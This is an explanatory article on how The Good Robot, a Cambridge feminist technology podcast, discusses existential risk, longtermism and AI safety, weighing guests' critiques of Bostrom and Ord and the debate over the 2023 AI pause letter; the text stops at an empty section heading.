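# The Good Robot podcast on AI safety, existential risk and longtermism

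## The podcast, its hosts and the terms of the debate

*The Good Robot* is a podcast about feminism and technology. Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney, two researchers at the University of Cambridge, launched it in June 2021 and have since released more than 120 episodes. Most are interviews of about half an hour with academics, activists, artists and people from the technology industry. They usually cover surveillance, bias in software, disability, and the labour and raw materials behind digital products. A few episodes discuss the idea that advanced AI might wipe out humanity, and the people who want to use technology to move beyond the limits of the human body. The hosts and most of the guests in those episodes are critical of both. Their criticism is part of a wider dispute between researchers who study the harm AI systems already do and researchers who try to prevent catastrophes from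 far more capable ones. Vox's 2025 audio series *Good Robot*, also about AI, is a different work.

### The hosts and their institutions

When the podcast began, both hosts were research associates at Cambridge's Centre for Gender Studies and also worked with the university's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which researches the ethics and social effects of AI. The podcast was part of Gender and Technology, a joint project of the two centres. Drage writes in *The Good Robot*, a page on the Leverhulme Centre's website, that the project aimed to turn scholarship into practical knowledge for industry, to let industry's methods inform gender studies, and ultimately to give AI developers tools for building more equitable systems.

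The hosts of The Good Robot explained in its launch trailer why they started the podcast. McInerney said they already spent much of their time talking about feminism and technology, and wanted to bring those conversations to everyone whose life new technology was shaping. She added that this technology is often less new than it looks, because it builds on older histories of inequality. Drage wanted to help listeners find a path between "naive techno-optimism, and fearful techno-pessimism".

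The donor Christina Gaw, after whom the hosts' first posts were named, paid for the early episodes. Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, later took over, according to the University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies in *The Good Robot Podcast on Gender, Feminism and Technology*. By December 2022, the closing credits of The Good Robot's *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods* named Gaw as the previous funder and Mercator as the current one. Mercator also funded Desirable Digitalisation, the research project both hosts worked on at the Leverhulme Centre, according to AIhub's *The Good Robot Podcast*. Several episodes in the spring of 2024 also carried an advertisement for another podcast.

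McInerney appears under her earlier name, Kerry Mackereth, in older transcripts, including the one from December 2022. The transcript of the February 2024 episode uses McInerney.

The Machine Ethics podcast episode *Good tech with Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney* gives the fullest biographies of the hosts. It lists McInerney as a research fellow at the Leverhulme Centre, where she co-leads a project on AI and international relations, and at the AI Now Institute, a policy think tank in New York. It lists Drage as a senior research fellow at the Leverhulme Centre. She began her career in financial technology and e-commerce, now teaches AI ethics to people who work in AI, and was building a free tool to help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act.

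Both hosts co-edited *Feminist AI: Critical Perspectives on Algorithms, Data, and Intelligent Machines* (2023), an academic collection, and *The Good Robot: Why Technology Needs Feminism* (2024), an illustrated book in which scholars, activists, artists and technologists complete the phrase "good technology is...". McInerney also co-wrote *Reprogram: Why Big Tech is Broken and How Feminism Can Fix It*, which Princeton University Press scheduled for 2026. Drage has written a history of European women's utopian science fiction from 1666 to 2016, so the hosts' objections to the literature on human extinction are unlikely to come from a dislike of speculation itself.

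### Three questions, and what the hosts mean by feminism

The hosts ask nearly every guest the same three questions: what good technology is, whether it is possible, and how feminism can help bring it about. The third question was vaguer at first. Cambridge's Department of Politics and International Studies (POLIS) worded it as "what does feminism have to say about it?" in its early announcement, *The Good Robot Podcast*. The hosts also adapt the question to the guest. For example, they asked Schuster and Woods how thinking about technology's risks could help.

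The Centre for Gender Studies calls the "good robot" of the title a "provocation" that invites guests to question whether good technology can exist and whose idea of "good" usually prevails. Derek Woods, who works on media and the environment, said that good technology should reduce economic inequality, which by many measures has grown since the rise of the internet. In The Good Robot's *What on Earth is Ethical Maths?*, the mathematician Maurice Chiodo said that some technology can be good, but none is good without qualification, because every gain in human capacity can also be used to do harm. The philosopher Stephen Cave, who directs the Leverhulme Centre, was more optimistic in *The Mythology of AI with Stephen Cave*. He credited technology, together with fair political structures, with longer lives and fewer people in poverty, though he acknowledged that these gains are shared unevenly.

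The podcast's questions focus on what a technology is for and who benefits. A researcher who worries about losing control of a powerful AI system would probably start with other questions, such as how capable the system is and whether its operators can stop it. The two starting points are compatible, but they lead to different conversations.

Drage says in the trailer that "feminism always asks questions about power." She calls it a common-sense response to imbalances of social power that still get people killed, violated and mistreated. Both hosts went further in Radical AI's *Feminist AI 101 with Eleanor Drage and Kerry Mackereth*, an interview released the day after the podcast's launch. McInerney described her feminism as an attempt to overhaul a world that is sexist, racist, ableist, homophobic, capitalist and centred on prisons. She also said that nobody should assume feminism is a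 neutral good, because many feminist movements have been racist or hostile to trans people.

The hosts' feminism is about much more than women's share of jobs in technology. They rely on intersectionality, a term coined by the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw for how race, gender, class, disability and other categories combine to produce distinct kinds of disadvantage. McInerney, who is mixed-race, gave an example. She had learned never to sound her car horn for fear of violence on the road, and assumed all women did the same until a white woman driving her somewhere used the horn without hesitating.

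Her example from technology was predictive policing, software that forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them. McInerney said that the FBI, in material from 2013, had excluded domestic violence from what such software would try to predict because it considered these "crimes of passion". She argued that the omission should add to a broader case against predictive policing, which in her view entrenches violent relations of power however well it works. She explicitly did not ask for better software that includes domestic violence.

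A second strand is embodiment, the idea that people think and live as particular bodies, with a sex, a skin colour, an age and a state of health. On this view, a theory that treats intelligence as separable from the body leaves out a large part of what it is to be human. McInerney credited this point to the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles and feminist scholars of science in the Schuster and Woods episode of The Good Robot. Drage says in the Radical AI interview that technology and humanity shape one another and that "we have never really been just human", rejecting the reading of this idea as a defence of natural humanity against machines.

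The third concerns who gets to supply knowledge. Drage told Radical AI that data is never raw and AI never neutral. She did not expect anyone to find a universal framework for AI ethics, because harmful bias has to be dealt with in the culture where it occurs. She gave the example of an online checker for British passport photographs, which she said was half as good at recognising Black women's faces as white men's. People whom a system fails in this way know something about it that cannot be seen from its average accuracy. Drage favours technologies that start from such people. Both hosts praised an app, co-founded by the film-maker Priya Goswami, that lets users practise difficult conversations about female genital cutting.

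### The vocabulary of the dispute

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The second category includes outcomes that people survive, such as an irreversible collapse of civilisation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in the early 2000s, and the podcast's guests on the subject mainly criticise his wording.

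Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, because so many people may live in it. Toby Ord, a philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* about existential risk, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that humanity has existed for at least 200,000 years and that the Earth may remain habitable for about a billion more, some 5,000 times as long. If the people who could live in that time matter as much as people alive now, even a small reduction in the chance of extinction may be very valuable.

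Transhumanism is the movement to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespan far beyond their present limits. *Implications of Transhumanist Future Visions on Present-Day Social and Technological Innovation* (Jeffrey, 2025) describes it as a philosophical worldview that has become a cultural movement. Its followers include Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and Larry Page, according to AIhub's *Transhumanist fantasies with Alexander Thomas* (2025). Many transhumanists hope for superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many people who study existential risk count superintelligence among the worst dangers, and some people belong to both groups.

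AI safety is the field that tries to prevent severe accidents, misuse and loss of control involving advanced AI. Its researchers might test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or look for ways to detect a model that deceives its developers. AI ethics could in principle cover all of this, but in this dispute the label usually means research and activism on discrimination, labour, surveillance, accountability and power in AI. Its researchers and activists concentrate on present harms, which AI systems and their supply chains already cause, such as biased decisions, surveillance and lost livelihoods. The labels can overlap, as in Drage's biography at Machine Ethics, which describes her as using feminist ideas to make AI "better and safer for everyone".

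People often hold these positions together, but none of them requires the others. Someone can fear extinction from AI simply because it would kill everybody now alive, without having any view about the distant future. A longtermist can be indifferent to living for 500 years, and plenty of work in AI safety deals with misuse that would not come close to ending civilisation. Drage's introduction to the Schuster and Woods episode of The Good Robot combines two of the positions, presenting the fear that AI will wipe out humanity and the dream of merging with it as the joint concerns of "transhumanism and existential risk". The pairing is partly justified for Bostrom, who has championed both, but it is too hasty a generalisation about the whole field, and an objection to transhumanism does not automatically count against AI safety.

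### The relevant episodes

Five episodes bear on these questions, some of them much more directly than others.

- 13 December 2022: both hosts of The Good Robot interview Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, who wrote *Calamity Theory: Three Critiques of Existential Risk* (2021), about Bostrom's ideas and what they omit.
- 30 May 2023: The Good Robot's *The Future of Life's Call for a Pause on 'Giant AI'* is a Hot Take, the podcast's format in which the two hosts discuss a topic without a guest. They respond to the open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The hosts later uploaded the episode again to correct a mistake, having called Bostrom a founder of the institute.
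- 6 February 2024: the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, in The Good Robot's *Why You Shouldn't Believe the AI Hype*, argue against inflated claims about AI and against the term "AI" itself.
- 2 July 2024: Maurice Chiodo tells The Good Robot why mathematicians should answer for the uses of their work. He is based at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Drage describes as "downstairs from us".
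- 13 May 2025: Drage interviews the film-maker and academic Alexander Thomas about his book on transhumanism, in The Good Robot's *Transhumanist Fantasies with Alexander Thomas*.

The directory radio.de listed 125 episodes of *The Good Robot* up to 29 September 2026, and two more had followed by 10 November. Directories differ by an episode or two, but the five episodes discussed here make up about 4 per cent of the total. Only the first two are mainly about existential risk. The Hot Take is the only one of the five in which the hosts speak entirely for themselves. In the interviews, the hosts give their opinions in their introductions and questions, some of which are long enough to amount to arguments, and the guests say the rest.

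Other episodes cover related topics but not the subject itself. In September 2024 the hosts ran a two-part series on the EU's AI Act, which Chartable's descriptions present as being about human rights, democratic values and the case for regulation. The closest episode from 2026 is McInerney's conversation with Stephen Cave, published on 10 March. Cave traces the modern idea of intelligence to eugenicists who used it to rank people and races. That history is relevant to any talk of "superintelligence", but he and McInerney do not discuss extinction. Moon FM's listing for *The Good Robot* includes eleven episodes from 21 April to 10 November 2026, on topics such as community-owned data centres, cochlear implants in India and far-right Facebook groups. None of their descriptions mentions existential risk, longtermism or AI safety.

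## What counts as an existential risk

Most of the objections to existential risk on *The Good Robot* concern one sentence by Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this definition by sorting risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A risk is endurable if people can recover or cope, and terminal if it kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. A stolen car is personal and endurable, and a fatal crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal.

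### Why longtermists put these risks first

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) argued for giving existential risks priority. He borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the second also prevents everything that could have come afterwards.

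Bostrom then estimated how many people could have lived afterwards. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, that gives 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is therefore worth a hundred million lives in expectation (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸).

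This is his most conservative estimate, and it leaves out other planets and minds that run on computers. Including them raises his lower bound to 10⁵² lives. He gives that figure only a 1 per cent chance of being right and considers reducing the risk by just 10⁻²⁰. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom puts the result at a hundred billion times a billion, which is only 10²⁰, so he seems to have made a slip that understates his case.

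Bostrom says the result assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person exists yet. Anyone who denies that there is a reason to bring extra people into existence can reject the result. Bostrom leaves open how to handle extremely small probabilities and infinite values, and he acknowledges that the gain from avoiding one catastrophe depends on how likely a later one is.

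Bostrom's practical conclusion is a rule of thumb he calls "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He also gives reasons for avoiding extinction that don't depend on large numbers of future people, such as a duty to pass on what earlier generations built and the philosopher Robert Adams's idea of humanity's future as a shared project.

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which includes getting stuck in a dystopia with no way out. His best guess for all of them together is one in six over this century, compared with about one in a hundred for the twentieth. Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, repeated the book's figures for the main sources over the next hundred years:

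| Source of risk | Chance of existential catastrophe | Direction by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that does not share human aims | 1 in 10 | mixed |
| Pandemics | 1 in 30 | mixed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | down |

Ord gave no new numbers because none had changed enough to affect such rough estimates. In a passage reproduced in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he asks readers not to treat the estimates as objective or precise, as they are meant to show the right order of magnitude.

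On The Good Robot in December 2022, Derek Woods said that "some would argue" AI has a one in six chance of driving humans extinct within the century, and neither host queried it. The number is almost certainly from Toby Ord, whose work Woods mentioned a moment later, but Ord's one in six covers every existential risk. His figure for AI is one in ten, and even that includes disasters that people survive.

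The episode's other errors matter less. Woods dated Bostrom's 2002 paper to 2003, adding "I believe". The transcript swaps the guests' names in their introductions, so Woods, rather than Joshua Schuster, appears to teach English at Western University. The names are correct after that.

### Is intelligence the thing of value?

Schuster said that he and Woods spent much of their book, *Calamity Theory*, on Bostrom's definition. He objected that it mentions only intelligent life that began on Earth, not human or animal life, so a catastrophe could do terrible violence to people and animals without counting, provided that the pursuit of intelligence went on. He added that Bostrom never defines intelligence beyond a thin, scientific kind of rationality. He considered emotional, artistic and social intelligence just as important, and asked why caring for the planet and each other should not count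 as superintelligence. Woods complained that the thing at risk keeps shifting between intelligent life, humans and civilisation.

Woods is right about the 2002 paper. The sentence after Bostrom's definition describes an existential risk as one where "humankind as a whole is imperiled", which differs from the definition. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, notes the same tension. But Bostrom's sentence also weakens Schuster's complaint, because it mentions humans, whom the definition leaves out.

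Bostrom addressed both points in 2013. He preferred "intelligent life" to *Homo sapiens* because our descendants might become a different species, which need not be a disaster. By "intelligent" he meant able to develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture. That definition is broader than Schuster acknowledged, although it leaves out care for others.

One of Bostrom's own examples counts against the charge. He imagines highly intelligent but unconscious machines replacing people. Their civilisation is rich and capable, but arguably nobody is there to enjoy it, and he classes this as an existential catastrophe. If he valued intelligence for itself, he would have to call it a success. He says that intelligence may be necessary for a good future but is "not sufficient". Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers adding sentience to the definition, so philosophers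 who work on the concept have also noticed its absence.

Alexander Thomas made a related charge in May 2025, against transhumanism rather than the study of existential risk. According to the episode notes on AIhub, he said that transhumanism reduces life to information processing and intelligence, "a kind of IQ fetishism". He explains his reasoning in a separate academic article, *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, which draws on N. Katherine Hayles's history of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He argues that some heirs of cybernetics came to treat information as needing no particular material to carry it. On this view, intelligence is only a pattern that can in principle leave the body, and humans matter mainly as the best processors so far.

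This fits Bostrom's 2002 discussion of "uploads", minds copied from brains to computers. The remark about IQ also has some literal support. Among the ways humanity might permanently stagnate, Bostrom lists "dysgenic" pressures, under which we might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile" species if intellectually accomplished people have fewer children. He then adds that IQ scores had been rising and that evolution is too slow for this to matter. Still, it is a eugenic worry in a list of threats to humanity, and a critic can fairly point to it. The charge is harder to apply to Ord, whose examples of what future people might pursue include beauty, freedom, adventure and art.

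### Genocide and colonial famine

McInerney brought up colonial history on The Good Robot, saying that people still do not understand the famines of the British Empire as an existential risk to the groups that went through them. She also asked who gets cast as the threat and who as the potential victim. In her research on anti-Asian racism and AI, she saw China presented as an external danger and white men in Silicon Valley as the people at risk.

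Woods agreed about the famines. In the original philosophical model, he said, past genocides do not qualify as existential and take a "backseat role" to an imagined cosmic disaster. (The transcript has him saying the model must "include" them, but his next sentence shows he meant the opposite.) He found it offensive to describe these genocides as blips in the evolution of intelligence. He also cited the Indigenous scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who finds it strange that white settlers now fear an apocalypse when Indigenous peoples have lived through one for centuries. Woods acknowledged that many people in the field now do policy-relevant risk analysis without using the extreme early model.

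Bostrom and Ord sort disasters by scale without denying that the smaller ones are grave. Bostrom goes further than McInerney asked by classing genocide as terminal for the people it destroys, and his example is the annihilation of several "Indian nations". A famine that wiped out a community would belong in the same category. He also writes that calling a global risk endurable does not make it acceptable or minor. Ord likewise sets aside new dark ages, "terrible though they would be", because his book is about permanent losses.

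Bostrom's wording is much harder to defend. He lists the world wars, smallpox, the Black Death and AIDS, and says that from the perspective of humankind as a whole even the worst of them are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He grants that they were tragic for those immediately affected, but claims, without offering evidence, that they have not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness.

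His ranking also affects what people do. In 2013 Bostrom warned against frittering away altruism on "feel-good projects", and in a footnote he raised the possibility that we should worry less about smaller disasters as we worry more about existential ones. It is therefore fair to describe the victims of smaller disasters as having a "backseat role". Whether they should have that role is a moral question that the definition cannot settle.

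The evidence on McInerney's second point is mixed. Ord opens his book with the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which American ships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine and a Soviet officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to approve a nuclear launch. This account does not portray the West as innocent. Bostrom's 2002 paper is more open to her criticism. He writes that new weapons technology can be an advantage when developed by "countries we identify as responsible", because it increases "our" superiority over potential enemies, but he does not say who "we" are.

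Woods also called the field strangely ahistorical. That is too strong a criticism of Ord, whose first chapter covers 200,000 years. But the chapter discusses exploitative labour and inequality between countries without mentioning colonial conquest. This is a loss even by the field's own standards, since peoples whose societies were destroyed could teach its researchers a good deal about how collapse happens and what survives.

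### Posthumanity and superintelligence

Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts existential disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. Drage said that the words come from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", which she read as about human conflict and spiritual emptiness. She objected to how nonchalantly Bostrom used them. Only "bang" and "whimper" come from Eliot, and Bostrom credits the other two to the title of a book on general relativity by the philosopher John Earman.

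Schuster objected to what was on the list. He said that Bostrom also counts humans never becoming transhuman as an existential disaster, and that this leaves only one acceptable story about the future. He found this "really astonishing", though he gave Bostrom credit for imagining utopias at all.

He has read the paper correctly. A bang is a sudden extinction, but Bostrom defines the other three categories by reference to posthumanity, a society of beings with far greater abilities and much longer lives than ours. In a crunch, human life continues but never reaches posthumanity. One of his examples is a world government run by a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that permanently stops technological progress. In 2013 Bostrom replaced posthumanity with "technological maturity", which means close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature, but he still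 held that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology might be a catastrophe in itself. McInerney said that, for Bostrom, we must leave our "mortal fleshy cells" and merge with technology, but the paper's definition of posthumanity requires neither.

The objection does not rule out the other kinds of existential risk. Bostrom thought a crunch much less likely than a bang and did not want it to dominate anyone's thinking. Someone who would be content with another million years of ordinary human life can stop counting crunches as existential risks and still fear bangs. Ord's definition makes this easier because it refers to humanity's potential and does not mention posthumans. But someone still has to decide what that potential is, and for Ord it is settlements around other stars.

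Woods also found it ironic that superintelligence is "both the goal and the problem". Bostrom said much the same in 2002. He counted a badly programmed superintelligence among his bangs, but thought a good one could advise on policy and help defend against other technologies. These views are consistent because the two would have different goals, set by their makers. His practical claim is weaker. He argues that we should want superintelligence early because we will have to face its dangers at some point "no matter what", which gives us a reason to hurry towards the thing he warns about.

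Others in the field reject that reasoning. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a programme director at the hosts' Leverhulme Centre, told the London Futurists podcast in *Human extinction* (2025) that "we don't need to do it this century". McInerney saw a different irony, which neither guest pursued: the upgraded human would depend on mining and energy use that harm the world's poorest people.

### Animals, consent and capitalism

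Schuster was surprised that so few people in the field mention animal extinction, the best available evidence of what extinction is like. His book quotes the Indigenous activist and writer Winona LaDuke. He said on The Good Robot that she argues no animal extinction happens without some oppression of people. He also discussed "value alignment", the effort to give machines human values, and said that humans have never aligned their values with each other, let alone with animals.

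The field's main texts mention animals, but mostly in passing. Bostrom's 2002 paper classes threats to biodiversity as endurable. In a 2013 footnote, he allows that a technologically mature civilisation that failed to help suffering wild animals might count as a flawed one. Ord gives the best reply to the charge that animals have no value in the theory, in a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *are existential risks just about humanity*. He focuses on humanity because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and he includes their effects on animals in the value of what they do. On this view, animals matter and humans are responsible for them. This does little to address Schuster's complaint that hardly anyone studies animals.

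Schuster also thought people in the field said remarkably little about consent, consultation, coordination and cooperation. He had heard a well-known scholar of existential risk propose research into making volcanoes erupt on command to cool the planet. Schuster said that most such volcanoes are on islands where Indigenous people live, and that the scholar did not mention asking them.

He is wrong about coordination, a constant theme for both Bostrom and Ord. He could have made a stronger case about consent. Bostrom argued in 2002 that if a country refused to join controls on self-replicating nanotechnology, others might have to use force against it before it had attacked anyone, and that in an extreme case this would be a duty. By 2013 Bostrom was warning that people could use speculative fears to excuse aggression and the loss of civil liberties. He also suggested that most people in the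 world would support reducing existential risk after proper deliberation, which may be true, though nobody had asked them.

Schuster, a guest, said that the field imagines radical utopias but never makes basic criticisms of capitalism. He thinks capitalism adds to existential risk by making everyone's economic life precarious. Drage, a host, closed the interview by saying that "the slow violence of capitalism" is not as "sexy" as sudden existential crises. Economic insecurity is a serious harm, but Schuster did not explain how it leads to extinction or permanent collapse, as his claim requires. Bostrom argues that markets supply too little protection against existential risk because whoever pays for it gets only a tiny share of the benefit. Ord said in 2024 that competition between the largest technology companies could push AI laboratories into riskier releases. Neither draws Schuster's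 conclusion about capitalism as a whole.

### How likely is the danger?

Hardly anything in the Schuster and Woods episode bears on this question. Woods mentions the only probability, one in six, and nobody asks whether it is too high, too low or impossible to estimate. The objections are about what Bostrom values, what he leaves out and how he writes. The notes to Thomas's episode describe transhumanists as obsessed with two extremes, radical abundance and total extinction, but give no probability for either.

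Even if Bostrom's definition of existential risk is a bad one, rewriting it to include animals, famine and emotional intelligence would not change how likely an AI system is to kill everyone. The expected death toll can also be large without counting 10¹⁶ future people, since a 1 per cent chance of killing the eight billion or so people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

The probability of an existential disaster is open to dispute. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that an estimate below 25 per cent would be misguided, but called this a subjective opinion. In 2013 he reported that people who had examined the matter typically put the risk for the century at 10 to 20 per cent, and that these estimates also relied heavily on judgement.

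Ó hÉigeartaigh, who reviewed the scientific literature on human extinction, said in *Human extinction* that killing absolutely everyone is "a really, really high bar". He put the risks from supervolcanoes and climate change lower than Ord does, and thought he might put the risk from AI higher. If developers build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, he saw perhaps a one in three chance that "it all goes pear-shaped". He did not expect experts to reach a consensus, because the answer depends on technical progress, governance, and intuitions about something that has never happened.

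## Whether present harms should come first

Someone can accept that AI might kill everybody and still think governments should first deal with the damage it already does. Drage and McInerney discussed this question in their May 2023 Hot Take on an open letter in favor of pausing AI development.

### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for a public and verifiable pause, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Other AI research could continue. The institute published the letter on 22 March 2023 and has since collected 31,810 signatures.

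Their main reason was an "out-of-control race" between laboratories to build systems that nobody, including the developers, could understand, predict or reliably control. They asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, give them even the most satisfying work, build minds that could one day replace humans, or risk losing control of civilisation. They did not want "unelected tech leaders" to make these decisions.

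During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would check. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic media, liability for harm caused by AI, public funding for technical safety research, and institutions to handle disruption to the economy and democracy.

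The letter uses the word "existential" only in the titles of works cited in its footnotes, and it does not appeal to the vast number of people who might live in the future. It also leaves out discrimination, surveillance and the workers who label data for AI companies.

### The hosts' response

The hosts gave their episode the subtitle "Doomsday or Distraction?". In the show notes for The Good Robot, they list four subjects:

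- how calling large language models "foundational" makes them seem inevitable
- the dangers of talking about an AI "race"
- why AI's long-term harms get far more attention than its immediate ones
- how race and gender shape what counts as an existential risk

The notes list topics rather than arguments. But the hosts ask why long-term harms get more attention than present ones, so they clearly already believed this was the case.

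They later corrected the mistake of calling Bostrom a founder of the institute, when he is only associated with it. The mistake mattered because it made the letter look like an application of his philosophy. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others, and the heads of several organisations. The letter does cite Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, directly after a paper Emily Bender co-wrote criticising large language models.

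A "foundation model" is a large model that developers can adapt to many purposes, and the name does suggest something that everyone else will have to build on. But the signatories did not use the term, and by asking for a pause they denied that ever larger models were inevitable. They pointed out that society had held back other technologies, such as human cloning. The hosts' worry applies better to the models that already existed, which the signatories took for granted. They looked forward to enjoying the rewards in an "AI summer".

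### The AI race and anti-Chinese racism

The signatories used the word "race" to criticise competition between companies, whereas McInerney's academic work is about the supposed race between the United States and China. For *Yellow Techno-Peril*, an article in the journal *Big Data & Society*, she set up daily news alerts on eight related topics in 2022 and 2023 and analysed the language of the relevant articles, which were mostly American.

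McInerney argues that American commentators present the AI rivalry with China as a clash of civilisations rather than an economic or political contest. An American general, for example, contrasted rival countries with "a Judeo-Christian society" that has "a moral compass". A journalist attributed China's advantage in AI to Confucius and the "docility" of its citizens. McInerney connects such language with the "Yellow Peril", an old Western fear that people from East Asia would invade and dominate the West, and calls the new version the "Yellow Techno-Peril".

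Her main concern is that this language makes Chinese people, including Chinese Americans, look like extensions of the Chinese state. She cites the China Initiative, an American programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. *MIT Technology Review* found that 88 per cent of the people charged under it were of Chinese heritage. McInerney does not object to criticism of the Chinese government, and refers to its "extensive and documented state violence" against Uyghurs.

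The article helps explain the hosts' claim that race shapes what counts as existential. The coverage McInerney analysed presents falling behind China as itself an existential threat to the United States. It would not be one under Bostrom's or Ord's definition, because humanity and its prospects could survive China taking the lead. Her close reading can't establish how common this language is. Her examples also do not show that talk about AI caused the prosecutions, because the China Initiative began four years before she started collecting coverage.

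McInerney and the Future of Life Institute agree about much of this. She cites the institute's 2015 open letter against a military AI arms race as an example of resistance, and she warns that race rhetoric may undermine safety. In its FAQs, the institute responded to the worry that other countries would catch up during a pause by saying that nobody "wins" by building uncontrollable systems. It added that six months would be too short for anyone to catch up. This second answer is weaker because it treats the lead as worth keeping.

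The rhetoric has continued. *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (Povolny, 2025) reports that in February 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, the chief technology officer of the American software company Palantir told Wall Street analysts that the United States was "at war with China". Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* reports that allies of the American technology industry criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on the "existential threat" from AI with two Chinese scholars. In that case, people used fear of China against someone warning about existential risk, so race rhetoric and warnings about extinction do not always come from the same side.

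### The case for priority

The argument for putting present harms first has roughly these steps:

1. AI systems already harm people, and the harm falls most heavily on those with the least power.
2. Extinction caused by AI is speculative.
3. We have a stronger duty to deal with known injustices than with speculative dangers.
4. Attention, money and legislators' time are limited.
5. Talk of extinction takes them away from present harms, and helps AI companies by making their products seem enormously powerful.
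6. We should therefore deal with present harms first and talk less about extinction.

Critics of the letter made most of these arguments in 2023. In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres complained that the letter ignored social justice and the harm that companies like OpenAI had already done. The article mentions reports of poverty-level wages for Kenyan contractors who reviewed graphic content to improve ChatGPT. In The Verge's *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, Sarah Myers West said that industry figures "position accountability right out into the future" by talking about hypothetical systems. She is the managing director of AI Now, the institute where McInerney has been a fellow.

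The claim about duty is purely moral, but the others are at least partly empirical. Present harms are well documented, and the institute does not deny them. How speculative extinction is depends on its probability, which is disputed, as described earlier. Attention is limited, but concern about extinction might take it from subjects unrelated to AI. The claim that it takes attention from present harms is causal and needs its own evidence.

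Someone could give up the claim that talk of extinction is a distraction and keep the moral one. A company that underpays its workers owes them better wages whether or not anybody talks about extinction. And proving that the talk was a distraction would not make extinction less likely.

### Shared remedies and severe risks

The letter's defenders can partly answer this criticism, since it names propaganda and job losses as dangers. But Torres was right about what it left out. In FAQs published nine days after the letter, the institute acknowledged discrimination, damage to workers and the environment, and the concentration of economic power. It called present and future dangers "not mutually exclusive challenges" and said it had supported the EU's AI Act.

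Some remedies would help with both present harms and future disasters. A company that must pay for the harm its AI does has a reason to prevent wrongful arrests as well as disasters, and a regulator that can inspect models could check them for both bias and dangerous capabilities. In *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), the Future of Life Institute and the youth-led campaign group Encode Justice rejected "the false choice" between the two concerns and asked the US Congress for a licensing system that would cover both general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrower systems. West, however, told The Verge that licensing could become "some sort of superficial checkbox exercise" that lets companies carry on without real liability.

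The two sets of problems are also causally linked. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that the social and political effects of today's AI can make other existential risks worse. If they are right, even someone who cares mainly about extinction has a reason to work on some present harms. But that person would choose the harms most likely to contribute to a catastrophe, which may not be the most unjust ones.

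The philosopher Huw Price objects to dismissing extinction as speculative for a different reason. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated about one in 100. Price suggests that for an AI that could threaten the whole species, we should accept no more risk than that of a commercial flight, which he puts at about one serious accident in ten million.

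One objection is that this rule would let anyone stop anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His argument is a good reason not to set the risk of extinction aside, but it doesn't show that preventing extinction should come before everything else. How to divide money between present harms and extinction risk also depends on what it can achieve, and Price himself recommends working on both.

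### Evidence from surveys

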